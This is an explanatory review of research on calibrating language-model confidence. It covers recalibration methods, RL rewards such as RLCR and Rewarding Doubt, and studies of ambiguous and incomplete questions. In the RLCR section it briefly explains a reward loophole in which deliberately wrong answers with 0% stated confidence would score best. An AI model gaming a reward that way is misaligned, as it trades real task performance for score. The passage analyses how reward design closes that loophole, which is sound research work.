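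Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold because different uses require different amounts of caution. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best at every threshold (unless it is always right), but a model that is told the threshold can adapt to it. Researchers can then check whether the model answers when its chance of success is above the threshold and abstains otherwise, without asking it to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the mainstream benchmarks instead of adding new tests for invented facts, since one such test would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

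The argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading. A training experiment gives more direct evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It reached 63% accuracy on the kind of question it was trained on, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

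The model was already badly calibrated on six unfamiliar question sets, and training it with a reward for correctness alone made it somewhat worse, raising the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

The cheapest correction is recalibration, which adjusts the confidence score and leaves the model alone. Temperature scaling does this with a single number $T$. For a confidence $c$ that an answer is correct, the adjusted confidence is

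$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula converts the confidence to log odds, divides by $T$, and converts the result back to a probability. With $T = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%, and 99% becomes 91%. A developer picks the $T$ that makes the adjusted confidences best fit a set of answers known to be right or wrong.

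Temperature scaling has a limitation that matters for obscure questions. A higher $T$ pulls confidence toward 50% but never past it, so an answer with 90% confidence and a 40% chance of being right will always stay overconfident. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$c' = \sigma(a\,c + b)$$

The intercept can move a confidence to either side of 50%.

Temperature scaling always uses an increasing map, and so does Platt scaling when $a$ is positive. These maps keep answers in the same order of confidence. AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change. If a wrong answer has 95% confidence and a right one has 90%, any threshold that accepts the right answer will also accept the wrong one, and no choice of $T$, $b$ or positive $a$ can prevent this.

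Recalibration can still improve ECE substantially. Suppose the flat model from the earlier example had stated 90% for all 1,000 answers instead of 70%. Its ECE would be 0.20 and its Brier score 0.25. Recalibration would lower every confidence to 70%, bringing the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21, but the AUROC would remain 0.5. If the model could answer only when its confidence was at least 80%, it would answer all 1,000 questions before recalibration, with 300 errors, and would answer no questions afterwards.

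*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature scaling on a Llama model's stated confidence, using 500 questions that required combining several facts. A single temperature reduced ECE from 0.357 to 0.185. A variant that predicts each answer's temperature from features such as response length reduced it to 0.166. This variant can reorder answers, because two answers with the same confidence may get different temperatures. Before scaling, 88.5% of wrong answers had more than 50% confidence. After scaling, 69% still did with the single temperature and 53% with the variant. Neither method can move a score across 50%, so this decrease probably comes from rounding or another implementation detail.

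### Different corrections for different subjects

A developer can improve calibration further by fitting a separate calibration map for each kind of question. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that fine-tuning and several forms of post-processing improved the calibration of question-answering models, and recommended calibrating at a finer level than the whole dataset.

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, define a stricter goal, which they call QA-calibration. Confidence must match accuracy within every group $s$ of questions and answers:

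$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = s) = p$$

With only one group, this is ordinary calibration. If the groups are familiar and obscure subjects, the flat model's 70% confidence becomes 95% on familiar questions and 45% on obscure ones. The correction turns the flat model into the grouped model without changing any answers, so both AUROC and the Brier score improve. It still preserves the confidence ranking of answers within each group, but it can change the ranking between answers from different groups.

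The difficulty is finding suitable groups. Manggala and colleagues use a small language model to turn each question and its answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. They then split the collection repeatedly to form groups of similar texts. Within each group, they sort the answers into bins by confidence and replace each confidence with the share of correct answers in its bin. These shares are unreliable in small groups, so another version first fits a curve like Platt's for each group, with the slope and intercept pulled toward their averages across all groups.

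They compared the methods by calibration error within groups. For Mistral on a test of academic subjects, the error was 0.639 with the model's stated numbers, 0.258 after Platt scaling and 0.149 with the second version of their method. But with Gemma and a different prompt, the error after Platt scaling was 0.201, not much worse than their 0.182. The comparison also somewhat favours their methods, because it measures error within the groups those methods use.

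Grouping requires more labelled answers, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Manggala and colleagues prove a bound on the error in every bin. To keep that bound within 10 percentage points, they recommend about 300 labelled answers per bin for a dataset of 1,000 and about 500 per bin for a dataset of 20,000. The smaller dataset therefore has room for three bins across all groups, and the larger one for 40. The method runs with as few as 50 answers per bin, but the guarantee is then much weaker.

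A language model can label answers more cheaply by comparing each one with a reference answer, but its mistakes weaken the guarantee further. With perfect labels, a bound of 15 points requires about 250 answers per bin. If labeling errors can shift a bin's apparent accuracy by 10 points, the same bound requires more than 1,000.

These groups don't overlap, but a question usually has several relevant properties, such as being about mathematics and requiring only high-school knowledge. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) handles overlapping groups with multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy in every group. The paper's example is a model that is calibrated on average but underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for theorems in advanced mathematics.

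The basic algorithm searches every combination of a group and a confidence level for the one with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the combination's size. It then shifts the confidences in that combination to close the gap. This can change the gaps in other groups that contain some of the same questions, so the algorithm repeats the search until all the gaps are small. It always finishes in a limited number of rounds.

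Detommaso and colleagues form the groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The basic algorithm tends to overfit, because a group may have very few labelled answers at a given confidence level. One of their remedies is to apply the same correction to all answers in a group whose confidence is at or below a given level, so that each correction uses more data.

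Labels can't make up for badly chosen groups. Questions about the birth dates of a famous athlete and an obscure one differ only in the name, so grouping by similar text may well put them together even though the model can answer only one correctly. A correction could fix Mistral-7B's uneven calibration across nationalities only if the groups separated the nationalities. Grouping questions by a familiarity signal from the model's activations might work better, but outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models.

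### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can go further than recalibration because it changes what the model states. Damani and colleagues developed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer's chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward simplifies to

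$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The model can't change $p$ once it has chosen an answer, so it does best by stating $q = p$. If its chance of success is 40%, stating 40% scores 0.16 on average. Stating 90% scores 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, and stating 10% scores 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

A model that states its confidence honestly earns an average reward of $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The squared error alone would not give it that incentive. An honest 40% would earn −0.24 on average, while deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, the best possible reward.

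The correctness term removes this loophole for the squared error, but not for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is $\log q$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If it replaced the squared error in RLCR, an answer with an honest confidence of 40% would earn 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again be better. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works if the correctness term has enough weight.

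RLCR gives the model no reason to abstain. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being correct has a positive expected reward if the model states 5% confidence, while a refusal that counts as a wrong answer can earn at most 0. So the model always answers, and someone else must decide which confidences are too low to act on. Kalai and colleagues' rule puts the confidence threshold in the prompt and leaves that decision to the model.

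In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions that each required two paragraphs of evidence. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, but two-thirds of the prompts left out one or both of the relevant ones. The model wrote its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence. The comparison included a classifier, a second model of the same size that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

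| Method | ECE / AUROC on the training task | ECE / AUROC on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR was about as accurate as training for correctness only, scoring 62.1% versus 63.0% on the training task and 56.2% versus 53.9% on other question sets. Its calibration advantage carried over to those sets, but an ECE of 0.21 means that stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

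Most of RLCR's gain in calibration came from the reward, not from having the model write out its doubts. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the correctness-only reward to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from RLCR, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

A version of RLCR trained on 15,000 maths problems had a less clear advantage. On maths, its ECE was 0.10, the same as the separate classifier's, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.78. RLCR caught up when the model was first trained on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, but this extra training reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

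### Rewarding the confidence alone

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score and close the loophole in another way. In their method, Rewarding Doubt, the model writes its answer first, and the training then treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. The model has nothing to gain from a deliberately wrong answer. With a 40% chance of success, the expected reward for stating $q$ is

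$$0.4\log q + 0.6\log(1-q)$$

The slope of the expected logarithmic score, $0.4/q - 0.6/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.4$, so the best stated confidence is again 40%. But the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Stating 90% instead of 40% lowers the average score by 0.75, compared with 0.25 under the squared error. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so the researchers keep the confidence slightly away from 0% and 100% when computing the reward.

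An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on trivia questions, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. On new trivia questions, its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe of the model's activations did about as well on ECE (0.019) but had a lower AUROC (0.817).

The results on other subjects were mixed. Training lowered ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On commonsense questions, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, though AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639. The probe transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.210 on the medical questions and 0.482 on the commonsense ones. Yax and colleagues found something similar: their models' confidence tracked accuracy on questions near the training questions and output consistency on questions farther away. Platt scaling might correct the level of confidence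 on the commonsense questions, since the trained model's confidence did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The benefit also depended on the model. The same training reduced the smallest Qwen model's ECE on trivia from 0.533 to 0.148, which still leaves an average gap of nearly 15 points between confidence and accuracy. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues' main model had 7 billion, so these experiments don't show how well either method works on much larger models.

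### Explicit expressions of uncertainty

In a study published in April 2026, Guo and colleagues trained models to signal uncertainty in two ways, one of which is a stated confidence $q$ at the end of the response. The reward is $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. This is RLCR's reward, because $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q-q^2$, so the experiment is a useful test of the same idea on a different model and different data.

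After training, the Llama model's accuracy on 2,500 factual questions from five datasets rose from 35.4% to 38.0%, and its average ECE fell from 0.408 to 0.119. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence after training is 3.5% in one table and 34.9% in another. Two tables also list different ECEs, 0.036 and 0.133, for what appears to be the same model with the same accuracy on the same kind of test. All the results come from single training runs.

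The trained model also had a milder form of the flat model's problem. It was overconfident on one set of difficult questions that required several facts, where it was right 28% of the time but its average confidence works out at about 44%. On easier trivia questions it was underconfident, with 68% of its answers right and an average confidence of about 48%.

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy target confidences, on the 500 questions used to test temperature scaling. Fine-tuning left only 7% to 9% of wrong answers above 50% confidence, but accuracy fell from 24.5% to between 21% and 22.4%. Reinforcement learning left about 3% and raised accuracy to 27.4%.

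In the second approach, the model writes a marker meaning "uncertain" while it is still reasoning. Unlike a confidence number given at the end, the marker can prompt the model to search for evidence before it settles on an answer. A correct response earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong response loses 2 points without the marker and gets 0 with it. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $3.5p$ with the marker and $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without it, so using the marker is better whenever $p$ is below about 57%. At $p = 40\%$, for example, the expected score is 1.4 points with the marker and 0.8 without it.

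After this training, the model used the marker in about 82% of its wrong responses, up from 46%, but it also raised many more false alarms, using the marker in 36% of its correct responses, up from 3%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, though not necessarily because of better reasoning. Part of the gain probably came from formatting, since the share of responses with a final answer in the required format rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

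Guo and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. Training a model to state its confidence as a number mainly affected the digits of that number and left the model's representations nearly unchanged. The researchers think the model already had a weak confidence signal and learned to report it better. Training for the marker caused larger changes in the later layers.

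### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold in the prompt | Prompt only | An answer key for grading | One ordinary answer |
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Any confidence score, including a stated number | Enough marked answers to fit one or two numbers | Very little |
| QA-calibration | A confidence score and the text | Hundreds of marked answers per bin for a strong guarantee | A small text model and some curve fitting |
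| Multicalibration | A confidence score and the prompts | Enough marked answers in every group and confidence range | Repeated adjustments, plus extra queries if the model describes the prompts |
| RLCR | Adjustable weights | 15,000 to 20,000 questions with known answers | Reinforcement learning with 32 responses per question on data-centre processors |
| Rewarding Doubt | Adjustable weights | A large set of trivia questions with known answers | Seven days on one Nvidia A40 graphics processor |
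| Uncertainty marker | Adjustable weights | 11,000 training prompts with known answers | Two Nvidia H100 graphics processors |

Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can use only the first four methods. Training takes more work at the start but little afterwards, since stating a confidence adds only a few words to each response, while output consistency requires generating several full answers every time. RLCR's written analysis is an exception because it made responses more than twice as long on the training task, although most of the improvement remained without it.

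All of these methods also need questions with known answers, which makes them easier to apply to trivia or maths than to incomplete requests. The question about the dog's dose has no single correct answer until the owner gives the dog's weight, so it is unlikely to appear in this kind of data. Researchers have to create such cases deliberately, as Damani and colleagues did by removing paragraphs from their prompts.

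## Does confidence fall when the prompt leaves something out?

In most experiments, a model's confidence drops when the prompt omits a fact the answer depends on, but not by enough. Most measures of confidence also drop when a question has several right answers, even if the prompt omits nothing.

### One question in three versions

A fair test changes what the question specifies and keeps the subject the same. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) does this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, the first question has one right answer, the second has several, any of which is acceptable, and the third lacks a necessary detail. One example is a question about which Indo-Aryan language is spoken mainly in the Jammu region (Dogri). If "that region" replaces "the Jammu region", nobody can answer without asking which region is meant. The paper calls such questions ambiguous, though this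 one is underspecified in *QuestBench*'s terms.

GPT-5 drafted the questions and human annotators checked them. GPT-5 was poor at writing incomplete questions. Of its 592 attempts, the annotators edited 218 and rejected 26.

Five models answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The researchers scored each answer with 16 measures of uncertainty. Five use token probabilities, five use agreement among sampled answers, and five combine the two. For the last, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. They marked any definite answer to an incomplete question wrong and accepted only refusals or replies that pointed out the problem.

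The main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well uncertainty ranks the answers. The researchers discard answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and track the accuracy of those that remain. They compare the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and for a perfect order, which discards every wrong answer first:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{uncertainty}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

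The PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Suppose four answers, ordered from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. Accuracy is 50% on all four, then 66.7%, 50% and 100% as the most uncertain answers are removed one at a time, which averages 66.7%. A perfect ranking would average 79.2% and a random one 50%, so the PRR is (66.7 − 50) / (79.2 − 50), or 0.57. The study, like this example, stops removing answers once 75% are gone.

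These are averages across the five models:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus incomplete questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Best measure of agreement among samples | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
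| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic Entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. Semantic Density measures how much of the samples' probability is on answers that mean about the same as the model's main answer. Semantic Density was the best measure on questions with one right answer, at 0.644, but its score fell to 0.427 when the researchers mixed in the incomplete questions. Its AUROC fell less steeply, from an average of about 0.82 to 0.73.

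On average, all 16 measures did best on complete questions with one right answer. They did worse in the other two cases, for opposite reasons.

### Several right answers look like doubt

Suppose a model knows ten desert animals and someone asks it to name one. If there are $N$ equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly, each answer gets $1/N$. The usual uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability:

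$$-\log\frac{1}{N} = \log N$$

The score is 2.3 for ten animals, even though any of them would be a correct answer. If a question has only one right answer and the model is split evenly between two candidates, the score is only $\log 2 = 0.69$, yet the model will be wrong half the time. Agreement among samples has the same defect, because a model that correctly names a camel, then a scorpion, then a lizard appears to be guessing.

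The measures worsened most for the two largest models. For Llama 70B, the PRR of Semantic Density fell from 0.814 to 0.320, and that of verbalised confidence from 0.764 to 0.076. For Llama 8B and Qwen, several measures improved slightly. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one valid answer and repeat it, while a large one may know several and spread its probability over them, which would make it look less certain.

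Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical account of the problem. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's. Total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ reflects how widely the true distribution is spread over the possible answers. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution $p$ is from the true one, and so how much the model has failed to learn. A user wants to know the second term but can see only $p$.

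When a prompt has one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. If the model spreads its probability widely, its error must be large. For example, if it gives no answer more than 40%, the error is at least $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$.

A narrow spread is weaker evidence, because the model may be confidently wrong. But a model that is good on average can't be confidently wrong very often. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of at least 90%, the right answer has at most 10%, so the log loss is at least 2.3. If the average log loss over all questions is 0.5, the model can be this confident in a wrong answer on at most 22% of them (0.5/2.3).

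Neither guarantee holds when a question can have several right answers. For any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the truth might match $p$ exactly, which makes the error zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, at most $1/K$, which makes the error at least $\log K$. No calculation from $p$ alone can distinguish these cases. Comparing different models doesn't solve the problem either, because three models that each put all their probability on a different answer disagree completely, yet the average of their distributions is exactly right if the three answers are equally valid.

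Tomov and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 questions. They estimated the true distribution of answers from how often English Wikipedia connects the subject with each answer. For a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They measured how often a method gives the higher uncertainty to the question with the larger error, with 0.5 again meaning chance. The methods scored between 0.65 and 0.91 on single-answer trivia, but between 0.49 and 0.67 on the new questions. Probes of the models' activations did little better than the other methods.

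That result makes the methods look worse than they are for most purposes. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but Tomov and colleagues count it as badly mistaken because it gives Anna no probability. *Why Don't You Know?* accepts any valid answer, and Semantic Density's AUROC on its questions with several answers averages about 0.68. That figure is poor but well above chance, and it matters more than the earlier result to someone who just wants a correct answer.

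Ambiguous questions are common in ordinary question sets. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) put their share at about 16% in TriviaQA, which Tomov and colleagues used as their unambiguous baseline, and at over half in AmbigQA, which was built from real search queries. The question of which rock is most common in the Earth's crust, for example, has two answers, granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that error rates rose strongly with uncertainty on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones, and they use a separate estimate of ambiguity to correct for this.

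### A single reading looks like certainty

A model can also be confident when the question is incomplete. If it always takes "that region" to mean Jammu, it will answer "Dogri" every time with high probability. Token probability and agreement among samples will then both indicate confidence, although the user may have meant somewhere else. In *Why Don't You Know?*, answers to incomplete questions got lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to complete ones.

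The models almost never pointed out that something was missing. Llama 8B did so for 3.5% of the incomplete questions and Qwen for 0.7%, while the other three always answered. This is partly because the prompt instructed them to provide only the answer, in one sentence and without extra text.

The published scores also show whether confidence fell at all. GPT-4.1 got 511 of the 539 complete questions right and answered all 539 incomplete ones, so 95% of its wrong answers in the mixed set were to incomplete questions. AUROC on that set therefore mostly measures how well confidence separates answers to incomplete questions from correct answers to complete ones. For token probability, that separation works out to about 0.73. This means GPT-4.1's token probability tended to be lower when a detail was missing, but the two groups overlapped a great deal.

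GPT-4.1's verbalised confidence was much better at detecting gaps in the model's knowledge than details missing from the prompt. On complete questions, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.92, far higher than that of any other measure. The AUROC for separating right answers from answers to incomplete questions works out at about 0.65.

On the mixed set, verbalised confidence was the best of the 16 measures for Qwen and Llama 70B, with a PRR of about 0.53 for each, but the worst for Llama 8B. The researchers also ran five of the measures on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before they answer.

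| Model and measure | PRR, one right answer | PRR, with incomplete questions added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, verbalised confidence | 0.625 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.4, best agreement measure | 0.745 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5.6, verbalised confidence | 0.478 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.6, best agreement measure | 0.623 | 0.304 |

For both models, agreement among samples was the better guide when every question was complete, and verbalised confidence was better when some were incomplete. Verbalised confidence may do better in the second case because the request for a probability shows the model its question and answer again, which gives it a second chance to detect missing information. But this second chance helped GPT-4.1 little, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

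### Finding the missing fact

A model's confidence may stay high because the model can't work out what is missing. In *QuestBench*, Li and colleagues tested whether models can identify missing information. Each problem lacks one necessary value, and the model chooses from a list which value to ask for.

The logic puzzles give rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". They then ask about another of her properties, and the model must find the unknown fact that would determine the answer. In the planning problems, the model has to rearrange blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked. It must decide which observation, such as whether one block is on top of another, would determine the shortest plan. Some planning problems are already complete, so the right choice is "No questions needed". The maths problems are grade-school exercises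 with one number removed, written either in words or as equations.

In tests that ended in March 2025, the best scores were 99% on the equations, 94% on the word problems, 50% on the logic puzzles and 47% on planning. The maths was easier partly because its problems averaged three or four variables, compared with 38 in the logic puzzles. A simple search program that looked up to ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems, so the models' low scores don't mean the right questions were obscure.

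Li and colleagues also checked whether the models failed because they couldn't do the reasoning. They put the missing fact back and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. GPT-4o's score for choosing the right question stayed at 27% on logic and rose from 24% to 33% on planning. So in these models, which are now old, solving a complete problem and noticing what is missing from an incomplete one were partly separate skills. The models also tended not to choose "not sure" on the planning problems when offered that option.

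### Warning the model that something is missing

If missing information doesn't lower a model's confidence, a warning about it might. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested this in *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026) with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They asked each question without a warning, then with each of three increasingly strong warnings. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis and advised caution.

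| Model | Accuracy, no warning → strongest | Verbalised confidence, no warning → strongest | Confident errors, no warning → strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

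Confident errors here are wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence, counted as a share of all questions. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to take in signals of uncertainty. But the researchers had not removed anything from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5's confidence was already slightly below its accuracy, so ignoring the warnings was appropriate. The other four models were overconfident, so their confidence should have been lower with or without a warning. The warnings did have some use for GPT-4o-mini, where a fairly small drop in average confidence removed about a third of the confident errors.

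In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted the correct option and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions, Mistral for 24% and GPT-5 for only 19%. GPT-5's average confidence was 69%, down from 81% on the original questions, while its share of right choices had fallen from 83% to 19%. It still made fewer confident errors than the others, on 19% of questions compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral. (The figures for Llama don't add up, because its confident errors outnumber its errors.)

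The choice of signal mattered here too. Mistral's verbalised confidence averaged 99.8%, but the token probability of its chosen option averaged only 66%.

Deleting the correct option is a questionable way to test how models handle missing clinical information. The case description was still complete, and a model that could identify the right drug could also detect that it wasn't listed. The accurate answer would have been "none of these", which wasn't available. A low rate of choosing "insufficient information" therefore shows that models will pick from a faulty list, but it is weaker evidence about whether they detect a missing symptom or test result.

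Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, a study from May, tested a warning that was true. They showed language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions. Two points on a bell-shaped curve, for instance, leave many possible bells. For each position $x_j$, the researchers calculated how much the curves that fit the points differ there, $v(x_j)$, and compared this with the model's uncertainty, $u(x_j)$:

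$$A = \rho\bigl((u(x_1), \ldots, u(x_m)),\ (v(x_1), \ldots, v(x_m))\bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the range of heights the data allow. It is 1 if the model is always more uncertain where the data allow a wider range. Calibration does not measure this, because a model can guess the right height even where the data allow many others.

Without a warning, the models' uncertainty often correlated weakly or even negatively with how much room the data left. Lei and Cooper then added a statement that the description was "underdetermined" and that many functions could still fit. The correlation improved when they asked about each position in a separate prompt. A similar warning about the color, texture and smell of food had little effect on the models' predictions, so the content of the warning mattered.

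When the models had to give all the heights in one reply, the true warning helped much less. In a single reply, each number depends on the numbers before it, so a model that starts on one curve tends to continue it. This resembles a model settling on one reading of an incomplete question. The result also suggests that asking separately about each thing that might be uncertain could help. However, the models answered without written reasoning, and the task was artificial.

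Lei and Cooper also revealed the points one at a time. Each new point can only rule out curves, so the range of possible heights never grows. Yet the models' token confidence first fell and then recovered, and the order of the points affected when it was lowest. Confidence can therefore fall when a prompt gains information, which is another reason not to use it to measure how complete the prompt is.

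### Models and people with partial instructions

People often leave things out because the listener can fill them in. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) compared how well models and people learn, through experience, which speakers' omissions they can safely fill in.

The builder followed instructions to make structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, as in "stack three red blocks, then put two blocks to the left", where most listeners would assume that the last two are also red. One speaker, Pia, left out details only when such assumptions were correct. With the other speaker, Lisa, they were correct for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder rated its certainty from 1 to 4 and then saw the intended structure.

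GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all gave average certainty ratings above 3.85 for complete instructions and built more than 95% of those structures correctly. Their ratings were lower for incomplete instructions. They were also lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. The difference was larger for people than for any of the models. Claude kept making the usual assumption in 92% of Lisa's incomplete instructions, although that assumption was wrong two times out of three, and Claude's certainty ratings barely changed. After working with Lisa, Gemini stayed distrustful when Pia took over, which few human participants did.

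The results from these three models are probably too favourable, because Bila and colleagues chose the models partly for giving lower certainty ratings when instructions were incomplete in a pilot. Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 built about as accurately as these three in the pilot, but consistently gave the highest certainty rating whether or not the instruction was complete.

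## How can an unclear request be told apart from missing knowledge?

A system should ask the user if the request is unclear, but look the answer up or decline if the model lacks knowledge. Either problem can produce a confidence of 50%, so the system can't choose what to do from that number alone.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) measured how much a clearer request helps by itself. They gave six models questions from AmbigQA, first in the original wording and then, where a question was ambiguous, in a version that specified one reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen mostly lacked the facts, so a clarifying question would have taken the user's time for almost no benefit.

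Ordinary uncertainty scores do little to help choose between the two remedies. Staliūnaitė and colleagues computed six such scores for Llama 3.1 8B, and each separated ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55. Probes of the model's activations did better, at 0.71 to 0.73. On TriviaQA, neither the scores nor the probes exceeded 0.57.

### Clarifying first and measuring disagreement

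One way to find the source of the uncertainty is to change the request and see what happens to the answers. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications $C$ of a request $X$, each of which settles what the user might mean. They attach each clarification to the request, have the model answer each version several times, and pool the answers. The entropy $H$ of the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

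$$\underbrace{H\bigl(q(Y \mid X)\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{disagreement between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(C \mid X)}\, H\bigl(q(Y \mid X \oplus C)\bigr)}_{\text{average uncertainty within them}}$$

Here $q(Y \mid X)$ is the distribution of the pooled answers, and $X \oplus C$ is the request with a clarification attached. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the request is clear, and a high value is a reason to look things up or decline. The term before it is the mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received. When it is high, there is reason to ask the user.

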